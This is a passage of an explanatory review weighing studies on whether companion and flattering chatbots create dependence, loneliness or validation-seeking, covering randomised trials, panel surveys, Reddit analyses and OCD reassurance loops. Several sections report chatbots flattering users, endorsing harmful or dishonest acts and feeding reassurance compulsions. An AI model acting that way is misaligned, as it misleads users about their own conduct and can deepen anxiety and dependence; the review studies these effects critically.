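The main classification used only the direction of the trends, not their steepness. Someone whose sadness rose from 10 to 12 out of 100 while their liking for the chatbot fell from 90 to 88 would fit the dependency profile. Someone who was very sad every week and liked the chatbot more and more could fall into one of the healthier-sounding groups. Kirk and colleagues also ran checks that accounted for steepness, but the profile has no clinical threshold, and people could fit it without struggling to stop using the chatbot or having their lives suffer.

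Kirk and colleagues express the effect of warmth as a "number needed to harm", a measure from epidemiology:

number needed to harm = 1 / (rate with warm chatbots − rate with cold chatbots)

One extra person had the profile for every 23 who used a warm chatbot instead of a cold one. The reported figures imply rates of about 25% with the warm chatbot and 21% with the cold one. One extra person had the profile for every 11 who discussed personal matters with a warm chatbot instead of policy with a cold one, which implies rates of about 27% and 18%.

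These numbers sound like a count of casualties, but they partly restate the fading of novelty. Warm chatbots started well ahead in appeal, so their ratings had further to fall, while ratings of the cold ones tended to rise. Sadness rose on average in every group. A person whose liking fell therefore had a good chance of getting the dependency label, even if she still enjoyed her warm chatbot more at the end than most people enjoyed a cold one. (Warm chatbots were still 4 points more engaging in the twentieth session.)

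The evidence for the figure of 23 is also weak. Kirk and colleagues tested only whether warmth made the profile more common, which gave a p-value of 0.025. A conventional test, which allows for a difference in either direction, would give about 0.05. The evidence for the figure of 11 is stronger, with a p-value of 0.002. The average rise of 6.04 points in separation distress is better evidence than either figure because it doesn't depend on sorting people into types.

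### Attachment without dependence

In the five-week Microsoft trial, attachment to the chatbot rose by 61% among people who used one for social and emotional matters, and by 28% among those who carried on as usual. The difference was 33 percentage points, but its confidence interval runs from 2 to 64. These are relative changes, so a move from 1 to 2 on the five-point scale counts as a 100% increase and a move from 4 to 5 as 25%. At the end, 36 of the 89 active users agreed that they felt attached, and one wrote, "I cried saying goodbye to them on Monday night."

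Chandra and colleagues compared the groups on 20 measures and found four differences that were significant at the 5% level. Only one, the rise in how empathetic people found the chatbot, would remain significant after a strict correction for multiple tests. But the result for attachment has some support from a separate question in the final survey, which asked whether people had developed an emotional attachment to AI. Active users averaged 2.21 out of 5, compared with about 1.4 in the comparison group, and this difference remained significant after a correction. Attachment probably rose, though by an uncertain amount and, for many people, from a low level.

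The trial found no clear difference in dependence between the groups. The questionnaire covered over-reliance, excessive use, harm to other parts of life, withdrawal and loss of control, and the overall difference was −0.7 percentage points. The interval ran from −12 to 10, so a moderate effect in either direction is possible. About a quarter of the participants dropped out, which makes the result even less certain.

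The same trial shows that a change within one group can be misleading. Withdrawal symptoms rose by a significant 18% among the active users, but they also rose by 16% among people who carried on as usual. The feeling of being unable to cut down rose by a significant 18% in the comparison group and by only 9% among the active users. That larger rise is not good evidence that carrying on as usual makes people lose control of their chatbot use, since scores like these vary a good deal in a small sample.

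Another test of dependence is whether people keep using a chatbot after a trial ends. Guingrich and Graziano contacted their participants four weeks after their study. Of those who had used Replika, 22% (14 of 65) had continued for at least a few days, compared with 62% (40 of 65) of those who had played word games. By then, six people were still using Replika and 26 were still playing. De Freitas says this complicates the idea that AI companions are inherently addictive. Very few people in the UBC trial kept talking to Sam after it ended.

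These results make it unlikely that a few weeks with a companion chatbot makes most people dependent. They are less reassuring about a minority, because if 2% of new users became dependent, a group of 65 would have about a one-in-four chance of including none of them. Wordle and the other *New York Times* games are also a demanding comparison, since many people have come to play them daily. And a daily crossword may be a stronger habit than a chatbot without causing emotional dependence.

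The follow-up also provides some evidence of selection. Everyone in the Replika group had used the app for three weeks, and about four in five then stopped. If the same happens outside trials, long-term users of companion apps are mostly the few who had some reason to continue, and those surveyed will differ from other people even if the app has changed nobody.

### What the trials say about creation

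Selection alone can't explain the loneliness in the French trial or the stronger attachment to warm chatbots. But these are average effects, so they are consistent with chatbots either amplifying existing traits or creating dependence.

Attachment to a chatbot is also an odd measure of a person's tendencies, because nobody can be attached to a chatbot before using one. Some increase is almost inevitable. Someone who grows fond of a new colleague hasn't become a more dependent person as a result. To show that chatbots create dependence as a lasting trait, researchers would need to find that people came to need more comfort in general, or at least kept needing it from chatbots long after the trial.

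Of the results from these trials, the rise in future demand comes closest to this, because Kirk and colleagues asked about AI companionship in general and not only about the chatbot people had been using. A single session with the same chatbots had no significant effect on this measure a month later, which might suggest that repeated use creates the demand. But they questioned the daily users on their last day and the single-session users after weeks without the chatbot, so the difference may reflect how recently people had used it as much as how often.

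People who say they intend to seek more AI companionship may not do so. A reinforcing spiral requires that they do, and most of Guingrich and Graziano's participants stopped using the chatbot when the payments ended. That is compatible with an average rise in stated intention of 6 points out of 100, which could mean that a few people continue and the rest stop.

The trials also cover only light use. In most of them, researchers asked participants to use a chatbot for five or ten minutes a day, and even the heaviest user in the OpenAI and MIT Media Lab trial averaged less than 28 minutes a day. The man with five virtual lovers spent about two hours a day with them. Heavy users may be much worse off than these averages suggest if the harm grows with every extra minute, or only slightly worse off if it levels off, as the appeal of the warm chatbots did. None of the six teams assigned anyone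 to hours of daily conversation, so we can't tell from their results which is true.

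## Loneliness and chatbot use over time

Unlike the trials, surveys can include people who chose to talk to a chatbot for hours, and repeated surveys can follow them for a year or more. But researchers then have to work out whether loneliness led to chatbot use or resulted from it.

### Depression among people who use AI daily

One of the largest one-off surveys measured depression instead of loneliness. In *Generative AI Use and Depressive Symptoms Among US Adults*, Perlis, Gunning and colleagues (2026) analysed responses from 20,847 American adults in spring 2025. About 10% used AI at least daily. Daily users scored an average of 1.08 points higher than people who never used AI on a depression questionnaire scored from 0 to 27, a difference of about 0.16 standard deviations. Among daily users, 32% reached the usual threshold for moderate depression, compared with 26% of everyone else.

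Perlis and colleagues adjusted for age, income, education and similar characteristics. Also adjusting for social media use made little difference to the link between chatbot use and symptoms, so time spent online doesn't by itself explain it. Personal use was associated with more symptoms, but use for work or school was not.

None of this shows which came first. Perlis and colleagues say their results are equally compatible with AI use causing depression, depression leading to AI use, and neither causing the other. People who used AI several times a day scored 0.86 points higher on depression than non-users, but no higher than people who used it once a day. This is slight evidence against AI use itself causing depression, but the estimates are too imprecise to conclude much.

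One-off surveys have linked chatbot use to both less and more loneliness. *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults* found that older people in Guangzhou who used AI for companionship were less lonely than those who didn't, but among the users, those more emotionally dependent on it were lonelier.

The American team's *Emulated trial of artificial intelligence use and subsequent depressive outcomes* (2026) imitated a randomised trial by following some people through three waves of an earlier survey. The team treated people who used AI at least several times a week as the treatment group and weighted the answers to make the comparison fairer. At follow-up, frequent users scored 0.18 points lower for depression than the others, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.94 to 0.59. If the weighting worked, frequent use is therefore unlikely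 to raise depression scores by more than about 0.09 standard deviations on average. According to HMP Global Learning Network's *US study finds no link between AI use and depression*, the researchers concluded that earlier one-off findings "may have arisen from confounding", meaning that something else caused both the AI use and the depression.

However, only 3,109 of the 19,099 people in the first survey took part again. The study also counted AI use of every kind, so it grouped people who used AI daily to write code with those who confided in it daily. It is good evidence that AI in general isn't making most Americans depressed, but much weaker evidence about the effects of using AI for companionship.

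### Distress before dependence

An early panel study suggested that distress comes before dependence. Huang, Lai and colleagues (2024), in *AI Technology panic—is AI Dependence Bad for Mental Health?*, surveyed 3,843 Chinese pupils, aged 13 on average, in the spring and autumn terms of 2022. Among pupils who were equally dependent on AI at the first survey, those who were more depressed or anxious tended to be more dependent by the second. The standardised link was 0.104 for depression and 0.078 for anxiety. Dependence predicted neither later depression nor later anxiety, with links of only 0.018.

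A pupil who was one standard deviation more depressed in spring scored about 0.07 points higher in autumn on a dependence scale from 1 to 4. Depressed pupils later turned to AI slightly more to escape their problems or avoid being alone, and slightly less for information or fun. Only the first two motives predicted later dependence, a pattern that looks like social compensation.

However, the pupils answered the survey in spring 2022, before ChatGPT and ERNIE Bot were released. "AI" included voice assistants such as Siri, so a pupil with a high score may have been attached to a smart speaker. The definition printed in the paper also lists ChatGPT and ERNIE Bot, so it is unclear what the pupils had in mind when they answered.

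With only two surveys, Huang and colleagues also couldn't separate lasting differences between pupils from changes within each pupil. A lasting correlation between depression and dependence can produce a lopsided result like theirs, because it creates a larger false effect on whichever score fluctuates more. Dependence may well have fluctuated more than depression, because pupils had barely started using the technology. Their conclusion that "excessive panic" about AI dependence was unnecessary was reasonable for the voice assistants of 2022, but we can learn little from it about chatbots that remember their users and say they miss them.

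### A year of surveys in four countries

The best panel evidence on loneliness itself comes from Dunigan Folk and Elizabeth Dunn's *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* They surveyed 2,149 adults in Britain, the United States, Canada and Australia up to four times over 12 months. PsyPost reports that each survey asked how often people had used chatbots socially in the past four months, including for company and for advice on life decisions. In each survey, between 26% and 30% had done so.

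Folk and Dunn measured loneliness with a single question about how emotionally isolated people had felt over the same four months, and with a broader measure of how socially connected they were.

| Measure | Did loneliness predict more chatbot use four months later? | Did chatbot use predict more loneliness four months later? |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional isolation (one question) | Yes | Yes |
| Social connection (broader measure) | Yes | No significant link |

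With the single question, the results look like a reinforcing spiral. With the broader measure, they look like selection.

Both results could be right. Someone who has just moved to a new city may feel cut off this month but still have her old friends and her general sense of belonging. If she spends her evenings with a chatbot instead of meeting her neighbours, she may feel more isolated by autumn without coming to see herself as friendless. Dunn favours this explanation. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, she says one wouldn't expect chatbot use to "reshape our whole self-image" and that any changes should be subtle.

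A less interesting explanation is that a single question is a noisier measure. A usually lonely chatbot user's answer is therefore more likely to reflect a good week, and her return to normal will then look like an effect of the chatbot. Researchers could test this by averaging the answers to several questions about recent isolation. If chatbot use still predicted later isolation, noise would be a much less plausible explanation.

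Whether the study supports a spiral depends on which measure readers trust. Folk and Dunn urge caution because their analyses were exploratory and they had not fixed a single test in advance. They would have reported a spiral if they had preregistered the single question as their main measure, but no significant effect of chatbots on loneliness if they had preregistered the broader one. The finding that lonely people later use chatbots more is more reliable, since it appeared with both measures.

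Folk and Dunn also recorded major events such as moving house, breaking up with a partner or becoming a parent. People who had been through a breakup tended to feel less connected four months later, but they didn't use chatbots more. This makes it less likely that such events explain the results. But surveys four months apart are poor at detecting brief use, such as when someone downloads an app after a breakup and deletes it three weeks later.

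### Advice, programming and emotional support

How people use a chatbot may matter more than how often they use it. *Investigating the relationships of ChatGPT usage for various purposes with well-being* (2025) followed 3,533 Japanese adults for six months and asked separately about uses such as conversation, seeking advice, translation and programming. At a single point in time, people who used ChatGPT to ask questions or seek advice tended to be lonelier, and this loneliness was linked to lower wellbeing. Those who used it to organise data had higher wellbeing. The indirect link between use and wellbeing through loneliness did not appear in the changes over six months.

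The study suggests that such effects may be short-lived. Selection explains the results at least as well, because it would produce a link in each survey but none over time. Programming was the only use linked to falling wellbeing over the six months, and loneliness didn't explain that link. Using chatbots for programming might lower wellbeing, but the study tested at least seven uses, so one could easily show a link by chance.

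*Perceived support from AI chatbots and loneliness among higher vocational college students* (Hu, 2026) found signs of both benefit and harm in a panel of 1,200 Chinese students surveyed three times, about eight weeks apart. Students who felt more supported by chatbots at the second survey were less lonely at the third, with a standardised association of −0.166. Between the first and second surveys, the association was only −0.043 and not statistically significant. But students who felt more supported by chatbots were more socially anxious at the next survey both times, with associations of about 0.16, and socially anxious students were later lonelier.

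A shy student might find it comforting to talk through her problems with a chatbot, and then find it harder to talk to her classmates. But Hu estimated that this effect through social anxiety added only 0.038 to loneliness, much less than the direct reduction in the second interval. The study measured how supported students felt, not how much they used a chatbot, so someone who talks to one for hours and finds it useless would get a low score.

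These estimates are fragile. Hu tried a random-intercept model, but it didn't produce a stable solution. The link with lower loneliness also strengthened from −0.091 to −0.165 when Hu adjusted for all the variables in the main analysis, including depression. The direction stayed the same, but the exact size is not very reliable.

### More time with chatbots and less with people

The year-long study of Character.AI users by Zhang and colleagues suggests how a spiral might work. People who used chatbots more intensively at the start later used them more for companionship and told the chatbots more about themselves. Those who first used them mainly for companionship later used them more intensively. The habit therefore seems to deepen in some users, including some who weren't looking for company at first.

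At the second survey, heavier users also spent less time with other people in person, and people who spent less time with others had lower wellbeing. Together, these links accounted for about 0.02 standard deviations of lower wellbeing for each standard deviation of chatbot engagement. But Zhang and colleagues measured time with other people only at the second survey, so a man who turned to Character.AI only after his friends moved away that year would fit the same pattern.

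The study also can't test for a full spiral, in which chatbot use and unhappiness increase each other, because its model has no path from earlier wellbeing to later chatbot use. It does show that chatbot use tends to persist and spread into more personal matters, though 108 of the 439 people who returned for the second survey had stopped using chatbots.

### Replika users before and after

For one part of *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (2025), Yuan, Zhang and colleagues studied what Replika users wrote on Reddit instead of using questionnaires. They identified 3,451 people who had used phrases such as "my Replika" in the main Replika forum, then collected each person's Reddit posts and comments from the year before and the year after their first post or comment in any Replika forum.

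For comparison, Yuan and colleagues collected posts by three other groups: people who wrote in forums about ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini; about voice assistants; and about films or cute animals. They matched the groups by propensity score, which is the estimated probability that someone belongs to the treatment group, here the Replika users, given what is known about that person beforehand. They calculated the scores from how often people posted, which words they used, and how many of their earlier posts expressed loneliness, depression or other distress. They then sorted people into bands with similar scores and compared Replika users with others in the same band, which left 1,984 Replika users. The comparison measured how much each group's language had changed from one year to the next.

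Software trained on posts from a forum for lonely people judged which posts expressed loneliness. By this measure, loneliness was between 63% and 106% higher among Replika users than in the matched groups, depending on the group. For suicidal thoughts, the difference was between 28% and 52%. Yet the same study's estimates of change over time look much smaller. They seem to be shares of posts, in which case the extra loneliness amounts to about half a percentage point, or one more lonely post in every 200. A rare kind of post can double without becoming common. (Even a small real increase in suicidal posts would be serious.)

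The matching can't rule out that a crisis caused both the Replika use and the distress. HIIT's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time* reports that the 18 users interviewed often turned to AI companions during loneliness, grief or a relationship breakdown. One man who had lost his girlfriend gave a chatbot the persona of a celebrity who reminded him of her. Suppose such a man posts cheerfully about football for eleven months, loses his partner in the twelfth, and then joins a Replika forum. His posts for the year would, on average, look much like those of other cheerful football fans, so the researchers might match him with one of them. He would then write about grief for months, whether or not he used Replika.

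Yuan and colleagues checked that the groups had followed similar trends beforehand. This check helps more when a crisis builds up slowly than when it comes just before the first post. They acknowledge that their method can't fully account for outside events that change over time.

One such event affected Replika users in February 2023, when many were grieving on Reddit after the company removed erotic role-play. Yuan and colleagues identified their users from posts written between January 2023 and February 2025. People who first joined a Replika forum to protest would have begun their "after" year during that upheaval, which the comparison groups didn't go through. Some of the distress may therefore be a reaction to losing a feature rather than to having a companion.

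Another problem is that the start date is each person's first post in a Replika forum, so all their posts there fall on or after it. Yuan and colleagues describe collecting people's entire Reddit histories, which would include those posts. One person wrote there about losing friends and asked whether Replika could help with the loneliness. That post would count as loneliness after adopting Replika, even though the writer was still deciding whether to pay for it.

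The software could make this worse. It was about 90% accurate in tests, but if it were that accurate on both lonely and other posts, and only 20 in every 1,000 posts were lonely, it would correctly flag 18 posts and wrongly flag 98. Such mistakes cancel out when all the groups write about similar things, but may not when one group starts writing about love and companionship while the others keep writing about films and smart speakers.

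Yuan and colleagues have shown that people write more about loneliness and suicidal thoughts after joining a Replika forum. This is a good reason to worry about Replika users, but only weak evidence that Replika made them lonely.

### How strong a spiral could be

The link from loneliness to later chatbot use is fairly well supported. It appeared with both of Folk and Dunn's measures, and Huang and colleagues found a similar link for depression and anxiety. Heavy users are therefore probably lonelier partly because lonely people turn to chatbots more, though none of these studies can rule out another cause of both loneliness and chatbot use.

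The panel evidence linking chatbot use to later loneliness is weaker, since it rests mainly on one question about isolation. The French trial adds support because it found that assigned conversations raised loneliness. Together, the panel and trial evidence makes it plausible that loneliness and chatbot use increase each other. But the evidence comes from different people over different periods, and nobody has yet shown both links in the same people with a reliable measure of loneliness.

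Any spiral between loneliness and chatbot use is probably weak in most people. Suppose a woman's loneliness and chatbot use both rise by one standard deviation. Suppose also that 60% of any rise remains after each four-month period, and that each standard deviation of one adds 0.1 standard deviations to the other over that period. An effect of 0.1 is about the size of the link that Huang and colleagues found between depression and later dependence. She would still recover, but more slowly than if loneliness and chatbot use didn't affect each other. After a year, she would be 0.34 standard deviations lonelier than usual, instead of 0.22.

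In this example, loneliness and chatbot use would keep growing only if the share of each that remains after four months plus the link between them exceeded 1. Folk and Dunn found no significant change in average social use of chatbots over their year, so there is no sign of such growth in the population as a whole. But some people recover from loneliness much more slowly than others. If 95% of someone's loneliness and chatbot use remained after four months, the same link of 0.1 would make both grow, and a few such people would barely change the average.

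## Whether flattering chatbots make people seek validation

Validation-seeking means turning to others, or to a chatbot, mainly for approval or reassurance. Like loneliness, it could reinforce itself if a chatbot's praise makes someone want more praise and return for it. Three claims about validation are easily confused: people prefer chatbots that validate them, validation changes their judgement, and receiving validation makes them seek more of it. Only the third would mean that chatbots create validation-seeking. A man may enjoy hearing that he was right to shout at his brother, and believe it, without needing approval more than he did before.

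### How often chatbots take the user's side

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested 11 language models and found that they affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. Their measure was

endorsement rate = replies that affirm the action / (replies that affirm it + replies that reject it)

On 3,027 requests for personal advice, human advisers had an endorsement rate of 39%, and the models' average rate was 48% higher. This appears to mean 48 percentage points higher, or about 87%, because the chart of these results labels each model with its difference from 39%. A relative increase of 48% would give a rate of only about 58%.

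The 87% rate counts only replies that clearly affirmed or clearly rejected what the user did. For a typical model, that was 885 of 3,027 replies, so a rate of 87% would mean the model openly endorsed the user in about a quarter of all its replies. Cheng and colleagues also tried other ways of counting the ambiguous replies, and the models still affirmed users much more often than humans did.

They also used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. In all 2,000 cases, the forum had decided that the poster was in the wrong. The models sided with the poster 51% of the time. Because every verdict had gone against the poster, any error by a model counted as flattery, so a model that judged disputes badly without favouring anyone would also have sided with many of the posters. On a third set of statements, about harmful or dishonest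 acts such as copying a former supervisor's signature onto a document, the models endorsed the act 47% of the time.

Cheng and colleagues ran these tests between March and August 2025, and newer models may behave differently. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6 when people asked about relationships, which suggests that developers can reduce sycophancy. Across all the personal guidance conversations Anthropic studied, 9% included sycophantic behaviour, according to a passage quoted by Willison (2026). The share was higher for conversations about relationships (25%) and spirituality (38%). These rates aren't comparable with the endorsement rates, because Anthropic's classifier looked for traits such as a willingness to push back and to hold a position under challenge.

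### The effect on judgement

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In two of them, participants imagined being someone the Reddit forum had judged to be in the wrong, and read a reply that either took their side or criticised them. In the third, they spent eight turns discussing a real conflict of their own with a chatbot that did one or the other. The table gives the estimated difference between the flattered and criticised groups on scales from 1 to 7.

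| Experiment | People | Feeling in the right | Willingness to repair the conflict | Likelihood of returning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, warm or plain style | 804 | +2.07 | −1.34 | +0.83 |
| Imagined dispute, reply labelled human or AI | 801 | +1.55 | −1.04 | +0.96 |
| Live chat about a real conflict | 800 | +1.03 | −0.49 | +0.61 |

Participants also wrote to the other person in the dispute. Of those who had read or heard criticism, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those the chatbot had flattered. The effect on judgement was about the same whether the reply was warm or plain, and whether participants thought a person or an AI had written it. Most personal traits also made little difference.

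The effects were smallest in the live chat, though still large for a single conversation. They may have been smaller there because people know more about their own quarrels than about a stranger's and have already made up their minds.

However, the comparison chatbot in the live experiment was instructed to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". The experiment therefore measured the difference between being told you were right and being told you were wrong, and some of that difference must come from the criticism. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge this, but they left out a neutral chatbot because people often took neutral replies as implicit approval.

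*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) found that people who talked to a sycophantic chatbot were more certain of their views than those who talked to a challenging one, but not significantly more certain than those who talked to a neutral one. In a separate study of 1,099 people, a single sycophantic conversation about a conflict didn't make participants blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than a neutral conversation did.

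Much of the effect on judgement may therefore come from the absence of criticism. Flattering chatbots would then seem to fail to correct people's views more than they distort them, though this still matters for someone who badly needed to hear that he was wrong.

Neither result is evidence of a change in personality. If an adviser you trust says you behaved well, it is reasonable to become a little more confident that you did. Cheng and colleagues asked their questions straight after the reply or conversation, so the extra confidence may have worn off by the next day.

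### Whether wanting to return is dependence

The word "dependence" in the title of the paper by Cheng and colleagues is based largely on the measure in the last column of the table. An earlier version, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), describes this measure as a single question about how likely participants were to use the AI model for similar questions in future. In the live chat, the flattered group rated this likelihood 13% higher.

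"Dependence" is too strong a word for this preference. People can intend to use a service again without depending on it, and the experiments didn't measure whether participants needed the chatbot for comfort or felt distressed without it. Some of the 13% may also reflect reluctance to go back to a chatbot that had just called their behaviour immoral. Participants were 0.67 points more willing to return when they believed a human, rather than an AI, had written the reply, although reading one message from a stranger wouldn't have made them dependent on that person.

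Cheng and colleagues reasonably argue that the preference still matters. Flattered participants also trusted the chatbot 6% to 9% more. If people return to chatbots that flatter them, developers have little reason to stop the flattery, and users may confide less in other people. But participants had only one conversation, so the study didn't test this prediction about what happens after many.

Kirk and colleagues measured separation distress, which is closer to dependence, and found that it rose by an average of 1.92 points out of 100 each week. But someone could miss a particular chatbot without wanting more approval in general.

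People who describe a craving for validation often describe an earlier need too. One person quoted in *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (2026) struggled with self-esteem, "and so I got hooked on the false sense of validation". *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026), a study of young adults, found that validation played a different role in chatbot use for dependent users than for non-dependent users. That could mean that validation makes people dependent, or that people who need validation become dependent more easily.

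### Three weeks of advice from a flattering chatbot

Ibrahim and colleagues came closer to testing whether validation changes what people look for, in five preregistered studies with 3,075 people in the United States.

The researchers first asked 228 people what they would want when seeking advice on a personal problem. Participants wanted emotional support more from someone close to them than from an AI (d = 0.77). They also wanted esteem support, meaning validation and recognition of one's strengths, more from someone close (d = 0.64). They wanted information from both about equally.

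Another 391 people discussed a problem with either a sycophantic or a neutral chatbot. The sycophantic one scored higher for emotional support (d = 0.54) and esteem support (d = 0.73), which are what people mainly want from their friends, but it did not score higher for information.

In the next study, 592 people had one of these conversations and then imagined raising the same problem with a friend, relative or partner. Those who had talked to the sycophantic chatbot expected to work slightly harder to make that person understand (d = 0.18). They also felt more strongly that they had already talked about the problem enough (d = 0.26). The second result suggests that validation satisfied people, at least in the short run, rather than making them want more.

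In the three-week main study, researchers randomly assigned 1,364 people to four groups. One group talked to a sycophantic chatbot that supported their views. Another talked to a neutral chatbot that offered several perspectives without agreeing or disagreeing, and a third talked to a challenging chatbot that questioned their reasoning. The last group had no chatbot and completed only the first and last surveys.

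The three chatbots ran on the same model, GPT-4o, with identical instructions about tone, so the sycophantic one was designed to differ in how much it agreed with users, not in how friendly it was. For the neutral version, the model wrote a reply and a second step removed any affirming language. None of the chatbots remembered earlier conversations. Participants had four conversations a week, choosing from 16 topics about something possibly unwise that they were considering or had already done, such as ending a friendship, refusing to help someone or neglecting sleep. Agreement is most likely to do harm in these situations, so the results may overstate the effect of flattery in ordinary use.

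Each week, participants rated how inclined they were to seek personal advice from their chatbot and from close friends and family. Both groups favored friends and family, but the preference was 0.37 points smaller on a seven-point scale with the sycophantic chatbot than with the neutral one (d = 0.19). The sycophantic group was also less satisfied with its real-world social interactions (5.51 out of 7 versus 5.70, d = 0.20). However, the two groups spent about the same amount of time with other people (d = −0.03) and didn't differ significantly in how well they felt other people understood them. Flattery also didn't clearly improve participants' opinion of themselves relative to the average person.

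Ibrahim and colleagues think the sycophantic chatbot raised the standard by which people judged their friends. Participants who used the neutral chatbot felt better understood by other people than by the chatbot, by 0.56 points. With the sycophantic chatbot, the difference was only 0.13 points. In a statistical analysis, this smaller difference accounted for 41% of the fall in satisfaction. The explanation is plausible, but the researchers randomly assigned only the chatbots, not how understood people felt. Someone who has just fallen out with a friend may feel both less understood by people and less satisfied with her social life, whichever chatbot she uses.

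The findings on advice and satisfaction are also less secure than they look. If the four groups were equal in size, the smallest difference that a simple comparison of two groups could reliably detect is about 0.21 standard deviations, and both effects were slightly smaller. Measuring each person several times helps detect smaller effects, but effects that barely reach significance tend to shrink in replications. Ibrahim and colleagues preregistered satisfaction, but only as an exploratory measure. The group without a chatbot did not take the weekly surveys that measured satisfaction, so the comparison is only with neutral AI. Flattery may have made people less content with their friends, or three weeks of balanced advice may have made people more content.

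Even if both effects are real, they don't show that people came to seek more validation. The weekly question was about advice, and about the particular chatbot each person had been using. The difference also appeared early and then persisted, which looks more like a liking for a pleasant adviser than a growing desire for approval. If approval made people want more of it, the chatbot's appeal relative to friends and family would probably have kept growing.

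In one contrary result, participants felt increasingly well understood by the sycophantic chatbot, and this feeling rose faster than with the neutral one. But in the trial by Kirk and colleagues, people felt less understood as the weeks went by. So it isn't clear whether the appeal of an affirming chatbot usually grows or fades.

In the last study, 500 people each talked to all three chatbots, unlabelled and in random order, for only three turns each, and then chose one to continue with. Of these, 54.6% chose the sycophantic chatbot, compared with the third expected by chance. They tended to say that it understood them best and was easy to talk to, but were no more likely than others to say that its advice was the most useful. Offering users a choice of styles therefore won't do much to protect them from flattery, although nearly half chose one of the other two chatbots.

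People may also like conversations that are bad for them. Anthropic analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude and found rare cases in which the chatbot undermined users' ability to make their own decisions. The Decoder's *"Daddy", "Master", "Guru"* reports that those users at first rated the conversations positively.

### The reassurance loop

The strongest reason to think that validation could make people seek more of it comes from the treatment of anxiety. Most reassurance is harmless, and Karr (2026) notes in *Digital reassurance seeking in OCD* that it can ease distress and help people move on. But people with obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD) have unwanted, distressing thoughts (obsessions) and perform compulsions to relieve them. Their relief from reassurance soon gives way to new doubt.

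Suppose a woman with OCD leaves home and wonders whether she turned off the stove. She asks her partner, who says yes, and her anxiety falls. The relief rewards her for asking, so she is more likely to ask next time. Psychologists call this negative reinforcement, because the reward is the removal of something unpleasant. Her fear persists because she never finds out what would happen if she put up with the doubt. Her anxiety might fade by itself, and there would probably be no fire.

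The standard psychological treatment, exposure and response prevention, breaks the loop at this point by having patients face what they fear while resisting the compulsion. Zaboski, Sugino and King (2026), in *The Patient–AI Relationship in Obsessive–Compulsive and Related Disorders*, explain that patients learn from the mismatch between what they predicted and what happens. Reassurance can end the uncertainty before they notice any mismatch.

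Other people usually limit the reassurance loop without meaning to. In Hepburn's interview *Is AI Triggering Anxiety and OCD*, the psychiatrist Elias Aboujaoude points out that a partner will stop answering after the third or fourth question about the stove, and that asking again becomes embarrassing. He and Ashleigh Golden argue in an article that chatbots remove this limit. Zaboski and colleagues add that a chatbot answers immediately, fits its answer to the exact fear, and can rephrase it until it feels right. It may also go along with the fear. If someone asks whether he could have caught HIV from a door handle, a sycophantic chatbot might list unlikely ways it could happen, whereas a therapist would want him to live with not knowing.

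Sycophancy makes the loop of seeking reassurance worse, but the loop can occur without it. An accurate answer about door handles also brings relief, which encourages the user to ask again. Removing all flattery from a chatbot could therefore still leave these users with a problem.

So far, this account rests on clinical reasoning and individual cases. Zaboski and colleagues say that no study has tested whether reassurance from AI weakens the learning that treatment depends on. *Can I Trust My Body?* (2026), a study of one person's use of ChatGPT for panic attacks over three years, notes that little research has followed such mechanisms over time. There is some evidence about how chatbots respond. Becker's Behavioral Health's *New audit framework finds AI chatbots reinforce mental health risk patterns* describes 810 simulated conversations between nine chatbots and artificial users, some with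 an OCD profile. The audit found that the chatbots could reinforce harmful patterns, but because the users were simulated, it couldn't measure whether the conversations made anyone more anxious.

*Problematic Reliance on Generative AI in an Anxious Young Adult* (Armstrong, 2026) describes the most detailed case, a woman in her mid-twenties referred to as Hailey. She had an anxiety disorder and had long doubted her own judgement and sought reassurance from others. In 2024 her boss suggested using AI for emails to customers. Over the next two years, she began asking ChatGPT whether her messages sounded aggressive, what a boyfriend had meant by a text, and whether they would get back together after they broke up. She knew about sycophancy, but asking for honesty became another way of seeking reassurance. She told the chatbot not to sugarcoat its answers, then asked, "Are you just saying that?"

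Hailey had written essays easily at university, but now she stared at the screen. In therapy, she decided that she had lost confidence more than ability. Her chatbot use rose and fell with the uncertainty in her life. She used it several times a day during a breakup or graduate school applications, but went days without it in calmer periods. That suggests her anxiety was driving her use, though it doesn't rule out that using the chatbot also made her more anxious. Armstrong says the case can't establish cause.

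Aboujaoude goes further in the interview, suggesting that chatbots may in some cases cause anxiety in people who never had it, which would be creating a problem rather than amplifying an existing trait. He and his colleagues are still studying whether this happens, and for now the claim rests on his impression as a clinician.

### Asking more or asking someone else

Chatbots could also take over existing reassurance-seeking. In *Reassurance Robots*, Barkhuff (2026) analysed 100 posts about AI from a Reddit forum on OCD, 31 of which described compulsions involving AI. Barkhuff reworded all the posts to protect the writers. One writer used ChatGPT for decisions because otherwise "I'd keep asking my parents all the time". Another had started asking ChatGPT instead of friends, and thought the friends believed the problem had improved. A researcher who asked this person only about seeking reassurance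 from friends would also record an improvement.

Suppose someone asks her partner for reassurance eight times a day. After she discovers ChatGPT, she asks her partner twice and the chatbot six times. She still seeks reassurance eight times a day, but now mostly from the chatbot. If she asks the chatbot 20 times, she is seeking reassurance more often, but perhaps only because asking has become easier, not because she has become more inclined to seek it.

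The same doubt applies to one of Aboujaoude's patients, a perfectionist who used to spend three or four hours planning a business trip and now spends 10 to 12 with a chatbot. He may be no more of a perfectionist than before, but now have a tool that can always suggest another route. He loses the extra hours either way, but they would be evidence that his perfectionism has grown only if he also took longer than he used to when planning a trip without the chatbot.

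Aboujaoude thinks something like this happens. He says that once people are used to instant relief, nothing else will calm their next doubt. Researchers could test his claim that people's tendencies change in this way.

### What would show that validation-seeking had risen

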